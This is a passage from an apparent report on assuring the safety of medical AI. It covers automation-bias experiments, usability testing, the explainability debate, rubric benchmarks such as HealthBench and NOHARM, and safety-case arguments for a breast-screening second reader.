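The abstract compares 92% with 29%, but only the 92% includes requests for a senior opinion. Without those requests, the comparison is 83% with 29%. Counting a request for help as a success is also generous, since doctors asked for a senior opinion in 40% of trials before they saw any advice. In about 13 of the 76 unsafe trials, the doctor would have allowed the dose, and in about six of those, the doctor would not have asked for a senior opinion either.

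The true figure in a hospital could be worse. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their extreme definition of unsafe doses may have led them to overestimate how often doctors would stop such doses, and that the simulation lacked the competing demands of a real unit. The doctors had no time pressure, and because a third of the advice was dangerous, they may have been more suspicious than they would be of a system that is nearly always right. However, time pressure may matter less than expected. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, finds earlier research on time pressure ambiguous and suggests that its effect depends on the task.

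Doctors can reject a bad recommendation and still be influenced by it. Doctors changed their own prescription in 46% of all trials after seeing the AI's, and the influence score did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. A team that records only whether clinicians accept or reject the advice would miss a doctor who rejects a dangerous dose but still moves her own dose towards it.

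The simulation also tested pressure from a colleague. In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two junior doctors who had stopped an unsafe dose then let it through. This rate of 2 out of 38 (5%) is very uncertain, with an exact 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 18%. But the finding adds a possible cause to the hazard analysis, and a study in which doctors read cases alone at a screen could not have revealed it.

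### Usability testing under IEC 62366-1

IEC 62366-1 is the international standard for making medical devices safe to use. It covers the user interface, including screens, alarms and instructions. The manufacturer first describes the users and where they will work, then identifies the tasks in which a use error could cause harm. A use error is something a user does, or fails to do, that leads to a result the manufacturer did not intend or the user did not expect.

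The standard distinguishes two kinds of evaluation. Formative evaluation takes place during design, to find problems while they are still easy to fix. Summative evaluation comes at the end and provides evidence that people can use the final interface safely. For the second reader, the summative test might ask senior readers to settle a disagreement, find a case the model could not read, and correct a recommendation they had entered for the wrong woman. Screening office staff would need their own tasks, because they use different screens and can make different errors.

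Observers record errors, near misses and hesitation, then ask each participant what she was thinking. If one reader out of 15 mistakes a blank result for "no recall", the success rate is 93%, but the team still has to find out why the error happened, whether a clearer display would prevent it, and what harm it could cause in the clinic.

A clinician can complete every task on the screen and still agree with a wrong recommendation. Passing a usability test is therefore no evidence that clinicians rely on the system safely unless the test includes wrong recommendations. Adding some to the summative session would be easy, but the session would then need far more cases.

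### Whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) found that doctors in the simulation did not look at the AI's explanations significantly more often when its advice was unsafe. They analysed the 19 doctors whose eye movements the equipment could follow. The explanations drew an average of 94 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one place) when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe. The AI screen as a whole did draw more attention when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations against 704. The usual argument for showing explanations is that a clinician who sees a bad reason will reject the advice. If so, the doctors should have studied the explanations more closely when the advice was unsafe.

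The sample was too small to rule out a real increase in attention to the explanations. The study also can't show how many more unsafe doses doctors would have accepted without explanations, because every doctor saw them in every case. The result does weaken the idea that doctors naturally turn to the explanation when something looks wrong. They also did not look back at the patient's chart or monitor significantly more often. Perhaps an extreme dose was so obviously wrong that they saw no need to investigate.

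Other experiments tested the effect on decisions more directly. Bjelogrlic and colleagues describe a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) in which systematically biased predictions made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and standard explanations did not prevent this. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study, participants saw heat maps with the AI's answers. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. The feedback helped overall, even though the model performed poorly.

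However, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, describes a study that varied whether recommendations were correct. Clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones than clinicians who saw none. But the review also links over-reliance to explanations that clinicians found highly reassuring. Explanations can therefore help or harm, depending on what they contain and how clinicians use them, so a manufacturer cannot rely on the general literature to show that its own explanations are a safeguard.

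Making people think before they see the answer may work better. Bjelogrlic and colleagues cite research in which such designs reduced over-reliance but were somewhat less usable. The trust requirement for the second reader already includes this kind of step, since the senior reader must record her own reading before she sees the model's. Radiologists may find that tedious, which is a good reason to test reliance and usability together.

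### Newer experiments on automation bias

Two breast imaging experiments differ widely on how well experience protects against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, reports the figures from an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

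Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 invented cases as written reports. Each case had two versions, one with a correct AI estimate of cancer risk and one with an incorrect estimate. The researchers randomly assigned each trainee to one of two sets, so nobody saw both versions of a case.

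| Readers | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: early-stage trainees | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: advanced trainees | 90.7% | 89.3% |

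Differences between the tasks probably explain much of why advanced trainees seemed harder to mislead than very experienced radiologists, which would otherwise be odd. Dratsch's radiologists had to interpret images and choose a category, whereas the trainees read a description of the findings and chose the next step, such as a biopsy. Someone who knows the rules can decide on a biopsy from a written description, whatever the AI estimates. The study with images is the more relevant warning for a model that reads mammograms.

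Early-stage trainees did worst in the cases that mattered most, when the AI gave wrong advice on a cancer. They chose the correct next step in 12 of 25 of these decisions, compared with 23 of 25 when the advice on a cancer was right. The study had no group without AI, so this gap combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. Without AI, trainees might have chosen correctly only about 15 times in 25, in which case most of the gap would be benefit. Also, because the patients were invented and had no biopsies, two radiologists decided the correct answers by consensus.

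Training people in AI may not be enough to prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan between June and August 2025. It compared physicians who received error-free advice from a language model with others whose advice contained errors. All had training in AI and could choose whether to consult the model. According to Bjelogrlic and colleagues, the training did not eliminate automation bias.

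Another possible remedy is for the model to withhold its prediction when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025) reports this result from an experiment with clinicians. Missed disease is the main concern in screening, so a manufacturer that adds this feature has to count missed cancers separately.

Clinicians can err by rejecting correct AI advice as well as by relying on wrong advice. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians ranked AI answers by how far they would rely on them. Over-reliance was similar for a model that could use tools (23.9%) and a version that couldn't (27.4%), but physicians distrusted correct answers at a rate of 4.6% for the first and 52.9% for the second. A test that measured only over-reliance would have shown little difference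 between the two. However, the physicians were ranking answers by how they intended to use them, and they may act differently when they have to treat a patient.

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show how using AI affects clinicians' skills over time. Bjelogrlic and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which endoscopists became worse at detecting abnormalities without AI after routinely using it. A radiologist who resists wrong advice in a test today may be less able to do so after two years of agreeing with a model's output.

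### Should explainability be a safety requirement?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods cannot justify a decision about an individual patient. They recommend rigorous validation, on the developer's own data and elsewhere, as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explainability. They also caution against requiring models in clinical use to be explainable.

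Jia and colleagues respond directly to this paper. They accept that current methods show only what a model does, not whether it should do it. But they consider it unrealistic to expect more of the methods, since clinicians can use the explanations to make that judgement themselves. They think explanations belong in the safety case alongside performance tests, clinical trials and ordinary software checks, but are never sufficient by themselves.

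The experiments on wrong advice support Ghassemi and colleagues, because clinicians often failed to supply the judgement expected of them. A 2022 comparison of seven methods that produce heat maps for chest X-rays also supports them. According to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*, the researchers checked how accurately the maps located signs of ten conditions, using human experts as the standard. In Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time*, one of the researchers calls such maps "not yet reliable enough" to validate individual decisions. Jia and colleagues themselves warn that highlighted regions may not correspond to anything meaningful to a person.

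The pneumonia case supports Jia and colleagues' argument, because reading the model exposed a fault that validation on similar records would have missed. But that model was designed to be readable, so the case supports using readable models more than it supports adding explanations to opaque ones. Explanations added to an opaque model may not describe it accurately.

Readable models can be less accurate. In the ventilator study, logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.827 and the neural network 0.923, so the team chose the network and explained it afterwards. They used an explanation method to investigate a possible fault. Two versions of the network gave different predictions for one patient, and the training data for the incorrect version included patients whose doctors later had to put them back on the ventilator. The method showed that some of these cases had pushed the prediction the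 wrong way, so the team left them out. This is a practical use of explanation before release, but one patient is limited evidence, and the medical literature had already given the team reason to suspect those cases.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* describes the objection that explanations are superficial compared with a model's real complexity. It also gives the reply that the ideal gas law is a simplification too, and still explains how gases behave. This comparison is of limited help because a radiologist looking at a heat map doesn't know when it fails, as physicists do with the gas law.

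Ethicists are divided on explainability too. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* reviewed 44 publications and found 17 that considered explainability a requirement and 27 that did not, though for some of the 27 this depended on the context. A common argument against the requirement is that it sets a double standard, because human decisions can also be opaque. A safety assessor needs to know whether a particular explanation prevents a particular harm, which these counts do not show.

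The two sides are easier to reconcile if the use of explanations before release is separated from their use at the point of care. Before release, developers and independent clinicians can use explanations to look for faults, and even an imperfect explanation is useful if it reveals one. At the point of care, an explanation should count as a safeguard only if a test shows that clinicians make fewer dangerous decisions with it than without it. For the second reader, this means keeping the requirement that a radiologist can describe the suspicious feature, and comparing how readers perform with and without the marked region. If they do equally well without it, the mark may stay on the screen, but the safety case should not rely on it.

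### How many clinicians and cases

The trust requirement needs 200 correct "recall" readings on cancers that the model missed. If readers spot 80% of these cancers on their own, the team has to collect 250 readings. It could ask ten readers to read 25 such cancers each or 50 readers to read five each, and the second plan is much better. Readings by the same person resemble one another, so they carry less information than readings by different people:

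effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of readings, m is the number per reader, and ρ is the correlation between readings by the same person. With an illustrative ρ of 0.1, ten readers who contribute 20 correct readings each provide as much information as 69 independent readings. Fifty readers who contribute four each provide as much as 154. If readers abandoned three out of 69 independent readings, the true rate could still be as high as 12%.

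Wrong advice should also be fairly rare in the session, or readers will learn to distrust the model. If the model is wrong in one case out of ten, a reader has to read 250 cases to see 25 wrong recommendations, but only 50 cases, which fit into a day, to see five. The readers should not all see the same five cancers, because the result would then depend heavily on those five.

Comparing two designs takes more data. A team needs about 200 independent readings with an explanation and 200 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that the explanation halves the acceptance of wrong advice from 20% to 10%. The intensive care simulation had only 76 unsafe trials. Recent trials are mostly small by this standard. *Trust or Verify?*, the protocol of the trial in Pakistan, records 50 participants, and a 2026 trial by Sheikh and Alizai of a nudge against automation bias had 72 physicians judge six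 cases each.

Usability tests can be smaller because they look for problems rather than estimate rates. A team testing 15 users has a 96% chance of seeing an error that one user in five would make, but only a 54% chance of seeing one that one user in 20 would make. Rare but deadly errors therefore need design safeguards that don't depend on the test. Expert review has a similar limit. If reviewers find nothing dangerous in 100 outputs, up to 3.6% of all outputs could still be dangerous.

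### Why a satisfaction questionnaire is not enough

The intensive care studies give manufacturers good reason not to use a questionnaire as evidence of safe reliance, though they may be tempted to because it costs far less than 50 radiologists' time. In the 2023 scenarios, doctors' ratings of how useful they found the explanations did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice. In the simulation, doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 on average, but those who gave high ratings did not look at the explanations more.

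Self-reports can still be useful. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues asked trainees to rate their confidence in the AI's estimate for each case. The median was 4 out of 5 when the estimate was right and 2 when it was wrong, so trainees had some sense of when the AI was wrong. But early-stage trainees still gave wrong estimates a median of 3, and they made the wrong decision in more than half of those cases. A single rating at the end of a session would have hidden the difference by averaging confidence in right and wrong estimates.

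Clinicians can be satisfied with a model and still rely on it dangerously, because a model that is usually right saves effort and is pleasant to work with. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a scoping review, warns that clinicians who highly trust a system that is wrong often enough can perform worse than they would without it. Only five of the studies it covered measured performance, attitudes and decisions together. A questionnaire can show whether radiologists find the model's marks distracting or would rather switch it off. To learn whether they keep a correct reading when the model contradicts it, the team has to show them wrong advice and record what they do.

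## Physician-written rubrics for medical language models

Sensitivity and most other performance metrics depend on each test case having one right answer, as when a radiologist compares a recommendation to recall a patient with the biopsy result. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answers in free text, and two doctors can give a worried patient equally good replies that don't share a sentence. Exam questions do have a single right answer, but models now get nearly all of them right. In a comparison reported in TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 97.4% of 500 medical licensing questions correctly.

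The faults that matter in free-text answers are hard to test with exam questions. A model may leave out a warning, present a guess as a fact, or answer immediately when a doctor would first ask how long the patient has been in pain. Deciding whether any of these is a fault in a particular conversation takes clinical judgement, so the corresponding requirements are soft constraints. Developers now usually test these requirements with a rubric, a list of written criteria, each assigned points, used to grade the answer.

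### How HealthBench works

OpenAI released the best-known collection of such rubrics, HealthBench, in May 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, and the model under test answers the last message in each. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks that includes HealthBench, 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote the rubrics. A language model generated most of the conversations from material the physicians had listed, and OpenAI filtered them for relevance, realism and consistency. Others came from adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model fail, as Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports.

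The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion describes something either present in an answer or absent from it, and is worth between −10 and 10 points. Negative points are for things the answer should not contain or do. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reproduces a conversation in which an emergency physician who sees about 15 cardiac arrests a month asks for a detailed account of the guidelines. The rubric for this conversation has ten criteria.

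The score for a conversation is

score = points for all the criteria met ÷ sum of the positive points

Physicians can't read every answer from every new model, so OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades them. It decides only whether an answer meets each criterion, and a program calculates the score. The main metric is the average score over all conversations. OpenAI also sorts the conversations into seven themes, such as emergency referrals and responding under uncertainty.

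### A score calculated by hand

Suppose the invented breast screening service adds a chatbot to answer women's questions. A woman of 58 writes that her mammogram two months ago was clear, but one nipple has started to turn inwards. She asks whether this is normal at her age and when her next screening is due. A newly inverted nipple can be a sign of cancer, and a clear mammogram doesn't rule it out. The rubric and both answers are illustrative.

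| Illustrative criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to see her doctor promptly, without waiting for the next screening | +10 | Not met | Met |
| Explains harmless reasons why nipples change with age | +7 | Met | Not met |
| Says correctly when her next screening is due | +7 | Met | Met |
| Asks about lumps, discharge or other changes | +6 | Met | Not met |
| Uses plain language | +5 | Met | Met |
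| Acknowledges that she may be worried | +5 | Met | Not met |
| States that the change is certainly harmless | −9 | Not met | Not met |
| Includes irrelevant material | −2 | Met | Not met |

The positive points total 40. Answer A earns 30 and loses 2, so it scores 28/40, or 0.70. Answer B earns 22, so it scores 0.55. Answer A is friendlier and more informative, but a woman who relies on it may leave a cancer untreated until her next screening.

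A larger penalty helps, but any one omission affects the score less as a rubric gains minor criteria. If the rubric also took off 10 points for failing to send her to a doctor, A would drop to 0.45, below B. But if the physicians added 20 points' worth of minor criteria that only A met, A would score 38/60, or 0.63, and B 22/60, or 0.37.

### How far physicians and the grader agree

OpenAI compared its grader with physicians using 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) later reanalysed these judgements. In most cases two physicians judged the same answer, and in 22.5% of cases the physicians disagreed. They marked 77% of criteria as met, and two physicians answering at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time, so the physicians agreed more often than chance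 would predict, but not by a wide margin.

GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", was 0.71. This is reasonable evidence that the grader is no worse than one more physician, but it can't show that the grader is right where physicians disagree. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* reports a much better result, 95.9% accuracy on 197 HealthBench items, measured against the judgments of two physicians, with a third settling their disagreements. The first two agreed almost perfectly before the third was consulted, so the items were probably easier to judge.

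All 60,896 judgements concern 34 "consensus" criteria, which several physicians had validated and which recur across 3,671 conversations. Because each criterion keeps the same wording, a hospital can see how often a model handles emergency referrals properly instead of relying on one total score. But physicians who accept a criterion may still apply it differently. They disagreed in 25.8% of cases about emergency referrals and in 30% about whether a model had sought the context it needed. The judgements did not cover the criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations.

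Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgements, so replacing unusually strict or lenient physicians would hardly help. Physicians disagreed in 28% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with about 13% when there was no uncertainty. Fuller scenarios should therefore reduce disagreement, but only a little, because missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference.

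### Are the rubrics themselves sound?

A criterion written by a physician may be clinically correct and still be a poor measure. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, used five language models to look for eight kinds of flaw in the 1,135 criteria of HealthBench Professional, a successor to HealthBench. By majority vote, the models flagged 56% of the criteria as too rigid or aimed at the wrong thing, and 89% of conversations as lacking a criterion that the question called for. These figures are weak evidence, because the five models disagreed widely about which criteria were flawed and no physician checked the results.

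Dixit and Hosseini's experiment with bundled criteria is more convincing. Suppose a criterion gives 9 points for naming at least one of three warning signs. An answer that names one gets all 9 points, but if each sign is a separate criterion worth 3 points, it gets only 3. Dixit and Hosseini split bundled criteria and had the same grader mark the same answers again. In conversations with an "at least one of" criterion, scores fell by 8 to 16 points out of 100, depending on the grader and the model that wrote the answers. Splitting "all of" criteria raised scores, because partial answers earned some points. The ranking of six models didn't change.

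A benchmark can still be useful for comparing models despite this, but an acceptance rule such as "at least 60 points" may not be reliable, because the result could depend on how somebody punctuated a list. Dixit and Hosseini accept that "at least one of" may be exactly what the physician meant. If so, the rubric should include the reason. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for neither explaining why one criterion carries more points than another nor linking criteria to the strength of the medical evidence.

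Physicians also fail many of the criteria. When physicians wrote their own answers for HealthBench Professional, with unlimited time and internet access, they scored 43.7 out of 100, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *ClinConsensus* that Chinese physicians' answers met only about 10 of the 30 criteria that other physicians had written for each case. This is probably partly because doctors write poor answers and partly because the rubrics require things that a competent doctor would leave out. In either case, an unmet criterion is not necessarily a safety failure.

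### Whose medicine, and which patients?

HealthBench covers 49 languages, but translating a conversation doesn't adapt its rubric to another health service. Zheng and colleagues built ClinConsensus from 2,500 cases written for Chinese practice. The general criteria behind its rubrics include prioritizing Chinese guidelines and not suggesting drugs that China's regulator hasn't approved. An answer could score well on HealthBench while breaking both rules.

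A grader may lack local knowledge too. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study set in Rwanda, attributes the difference between human and model graders mainly to the humans' knowledge of the clinical context. The researchers used simple prompts and expect that adding Rwandan guidelines might narrow the gap.

Some dangerous situations are also rare in the test set. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) identified 332 conversations about mental health in HealthBench. Judging from the percentages it reports, 89 concerned postpartum depression, 15 a suicidal crisis and only three psychosis. Average scores for mental health differed from the overall scores by less than 0.05, so the overall average was a reasonable guide to performance on mental health as a whole. But if a model handled all 15 suicidal crises safely, its true failure rate in such conversations could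 still be as high as 22%.

### Recent scores and successors

When HealthBench appeared, its "Hard" subset consisted of 1,000 conversations on which the leading models scored below 32%. In the comparison that TechTarget reports, GPT-5.2 scored 88 out of 100 on 500 HealthBench items, Gemini 3.1 Pro 79 and Claude Opus 4.6 77. A score on a sample may not match one on the full set, but scores this high leave less room to distinguish future models. Models with high average scores can also be unreliable. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower, and that models were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing context.

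OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in April 2026. Its 525 conversations cover consultations, documentation and medical research. In about a third of them, physicians tried to expose the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI deliberately included a high share of hard cases. At release, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 on its own. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, and GPT-5.2, which had reached 88 on the older items, scored 45.9. The Decoder points out that OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it, though other researchers can use the published dataset to check the scores.

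MentalHealthBench, a related benchmark that shares several authors with HealthBench, contains 1,215 conversations in 11 languages, and 39% of its criteria are penalties. Penalties reverse the effect of splitting criteria. An "at least one of" penalty deducts its full points for a single fault, so splitting it usually raises scores.

### Counting harm directly

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark in *First, do NOHARM* around the harm that an answer could cause. It contains 100 cases based on real questions that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists, plus 1,000 variants that change details without changing the right advice. For each case, the researchers listed actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic, for a total of 4,249 across the cases.

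Three physicians independently rated every action from 1 to 9. A rating of 9 means that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a rating of 1 means that taking it could cause severe harm. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe; otherwise it drops one level. A model then matches each answer to the list of actions. Its decisions agreed with physicians' decisions slightly more than physicians' decisions agreed with each other (kappa 0.80 versus 0.78).

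Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. More than 80% of severe errors were omissions, like the missing advice in Answer A. Doing nothing would have carried the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst model was safer than no advice, though its fluent answers might suggest a larger difference.

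These rates don't predict how many patients would be hurt. The grader often marked advice as missing when the answer implied it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which doctors may add themselves. In a randomised study of 101 physicians, those with access to AI wrote better plans than those without, but they often left out valuable recommendations that the AI had given them.

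Products can also rank differently on NOHARM and HealthBench. The clinical search tools did better than general models on NOHARM, while the two specialised tools in TechTarget's report did worse than general models on HealthBench. The studies used different tasks and model versions, so neither ranking is wrong, but a hospital might well choose a different product depending on which benchmark it used.

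NOHARM also has a summed score, which weights mild, moderate and severe harms 1:8:24, so three moderate items count as much as one severe item. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because they kept the ranking of models stable, a statistical rather than a clinical reason. The 30-point penalty in the retrained AI Clinician had a similar weakness. The share of cases with potential for severe harm avoids the problem because good advice elsewhere in an answer can't cancel a severe error.

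### What points do to a requirement

Rubrics are a considerable improvement on requiring a chatbot to be "safe and helpful". Each criterion describes observable behaviour, and a manufacturer can reuse it on the next version of the model. A physician who disagrees can point to the sentence or number she would change. Physician-written rubrics also fit NHS Digital's idea of set criteria that may be largely qualitative.

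Adding up the points is a problem because it lets other criteria offset a hard constraint. In the illustrative rubric, sending the woman to a doctor is worth as much as plain language and sympathy together, so a response can make up for a missing referral by providing both. The physician who wrote those numbers probably meant that the referral was very important. She is unlikely to have meant that sympathy and plain language could replace it.

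This matters more when developers train models on rubrics, as in *CLR-voyance* (2026), because training then favors whatever earns points most easily. General criteria, such as those on communication and disclaimers, may be easier to meet. Across 11 models tested on ClinConsensus, answers met 60% of them but only 39% of criteria about the medical content of the case. A negative criterion works like a penalty term, but some scoring rules limit how much it can lower the score. *LiveMedBench* (2026) raises any negative total to zero, so once an answer reaches zero, further dangerous advice doesn't lower its score.

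### Vetoes, separate counts and local rubrics

A veto criterion is one that an answer must meet regardless of its total score. Answer A would fail for not sending the woman to a doctor, and the service would compare scores only among answers that had passed. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* uses something close to this to pick examples of good answers, which must meet every positive criterion and trigger no negative one. That standard would be far too strict for accepting answers, since physicians themselves met only a third of the criteria in ClinConsensus. A rubric should contain few veto criteria and state the hazard each one prevents.

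Zheng and colleagues set a minimum number of criteria instead. An answer that meets fewer than 10 of the 30 scores zero, and above that the score rises in equal steps. This rule lowered GPT-5.2's score from 52.1% to 32.9%. The threshold penalises answers that get only a few scattered details right, but no single criterion is mandatory, so an answer that met 29 criteria and missed only the instruction to call an ambulance would still score 95%. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights don't reflect how serious each error is, and leave penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

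Vetoes also increase the effect of the grader's mistakes. If a grader makes mistakes about 4% of the time and an answer has to pass five vetoes, about 18% of safe answers will fail at least one by mistake, assuming the errors are independent. The grader will also miss some dangerous answers, so physicians should read every failure and a sample of the passes. A chatbot could pass the illustrative veto by sending every woman to a doctor, so the service also needs to count unnecessary referrals.

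Graders should also keep to yes-or-no questions. The models that Dixit and Hosseini used as graders agreed closely on whether an answer met a criterion (kappa of 0.74 to 0.88), but *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study in which different models barely agreed when they gave answers an overall score. Even with yes-or-no questions, some graders are stricter than others. On ClinConsensus, GPT-5.1 marked 37% of criteria as met, while two groups of physicians marked 51% and 54%. A manufacturer that sets a pass mark therefore also has to commit to a specific grader.

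Reporting severe failures separately is easier than agreeing on vetoes, because it needs no change to the scoring. For the screening chatbot, the report might show that 6 of 300 answers to women with a warning sign failed to send them to a doctor, and print all six. In June 2026, OpenAI said that its GPT-5.5 Instant missed fewer red flags than physicians did and failed to ask for context less often. These are the right kind of results to report, but Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* notes that OpenAI ran the tests itself and hadn't published the results for outside review.

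A rubric for one clinical setting can include details that a general one can't, such as which clinic the woman should phone. It can also concentrate on the few conversations that are dangerous in that setting, whereas HealthBench has only three conversations on psychosis. A local rubric won't necessarily be harder for the models. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a Kenyan study, all five models had a better than 90% chance of a high rating in every area assessed, so the test could barely distinguish between them.

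Small projects also tend to rely on one expert. In *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, a benchmark for drugs that protect the kidneys, the lead researcher wrote the rules, the cases and the correct answers, and was also the main rater. The second rater applied the same rules, so agreement between the two doesn't show that the rubric is right. For the screening chatbot, a breast specialist who didn't write the rubric should review it before any testing, starting with the vetoes.

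## Deciding whether the evidence is enough: the safety case and monitoring in use

The manufacturer of the invented second reader now has sensitivity figures, a hazard table, results from radiologists who saw wrong advice, and those radiologists' comments. A hospital still has to decide whether to switch the model on. A safety case sets out the reasoning from the evidence to that decision, so that anyone who disagrees can identify the step they reject.

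### Drawing the argument

Hawkins and colleagues present their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing safety arguments that engineers use in many industries. It has four main elements:

- a claim, which is a statement someone could dispute, such as "the model finds at least 88% of cancers" (GSN's own word is "goal");
- a strategy, which explains how smaller claims add up to a larger one, for example by taking each type of X-ray machine in turn;
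- context, such as the hospital, the women screened and the version of the model;
- evidence, such as a test report, which supports the claims at the bottom.

The writer can also attach assumptions and justifications. A small diamond under a claim or strategy means this part of the argument is still to be developed.

In stage 2 of AMLAS, the top claim is that the model satisfies the safety requirements that the wider system places on it. This is supported by the claims that the developers correctly translated those requirements into ML safety requirements and that the model meets them. Strategy S2.2 divides the second claim by type of requirement. One branch covers performance and another covers robustness, and each takes its requirements one at a time and leads down to test results. A diamond under S2.2 stands for other types of requirement, such as interpretability, where they bear on safety.

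Soft constraints belong at that diamond. NHS Digital advises manufacturers to extend this part of the argument by replacing the diamond with claims and evidence. For the second reader, one new claim might be that a radiologist can recognise the reason for a recall in the region the model marks. The evidence would be the readers' descriptions of 100 past cancers. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) offers manufacturers a reusable argument for this property.

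Reliance fits less well, because stage 2 covers only the model, while reliance also depends on the radiologist. Hawkins and colleagues foresee the general problem and give the example of response time, which developers cannot test on the model alone because it depends partly on the hardware. Developers must record such a requirement in a justification beside the argument, and the safety process for the whole system must address it. A manufacturer that only extends S2.2 will therefore leave most of the reliance argument unwritten.

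### An argument that readers rely on the model safely

For the second reader, the top claim is that senior readers rely on its recommendations safely enough at this hospital. The context is that the senior reader records her own opinion before she sees the model's, the workload is normal and the model is the current version. The strategy is to argue that the team chose the right requirements, that readers met them in a test, and that readers will keep meeting them in use. All the results are illustrative.

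| Claim | Illustrative evidence | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements cover the ways in which reliance could harm a patient | The hazard table, which two radiologists and a patient representative reviewed | They could only list the hazards they thought of, and nobody asked the staff who send the recall letters |
| Readers keep a correct "recall" reading when the model is wrong | 50 readers abandoned 7 of 200 such readings, and the limit was 10 | They knew it was a test, and the model was wrong more often than it would be in the clinic |
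| Readers accept the model's correct advice when they were wrong at first | They changed their minds in 70 of 100 such cases | The cases came from an archive that may hold mostly obvious cancers |
| Readers form their own opinion first | The software log shows an entry before every display of the model's opinion | A busy reader may enter anything to unlock the display |
| Reliance stays safe after months of use | None yet, only a monitoring plan | Readers may check less once they have seen the model be right a thousand times |

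The second claim passes its acceptance rule, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4% to 7%, or slightly wider after accounting for each reader contributing several readings. The last claim should carry a diamond. A clinical safety officer could reasonably conclude that this evidence is enough to start using the model under close monitoring, but not enough to settle the question of reliance.

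The fourth doubt is the easiest to investigate. If the log also records how long each reader looked at the images before her first entry, the team can see whether some entries came after only two or three seconds.

### What the York cases left open

*Perspectives on Assurance Case Development for Retinal Disease Diagnosis Using Deep Learning* (Picardi and Habli, 2019) presents a real assurance case with a similar gap. An assurance case is a safety case that may also argue for properties other than safety. This one is for a system that De Fauw and colleagues built with data from Moorfields Eye Hospital. The system has two neural networks. The first turns a three-dimensional scan of the back of the eye into a map of its tissues, and the second uses the map to recommend one of four levels of referral.

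On scans alone, the system matched the best two of eight experts and did better than the other six. The experts improved when they could also see clinical notes and a second kind of image, but the system still matched the best five.

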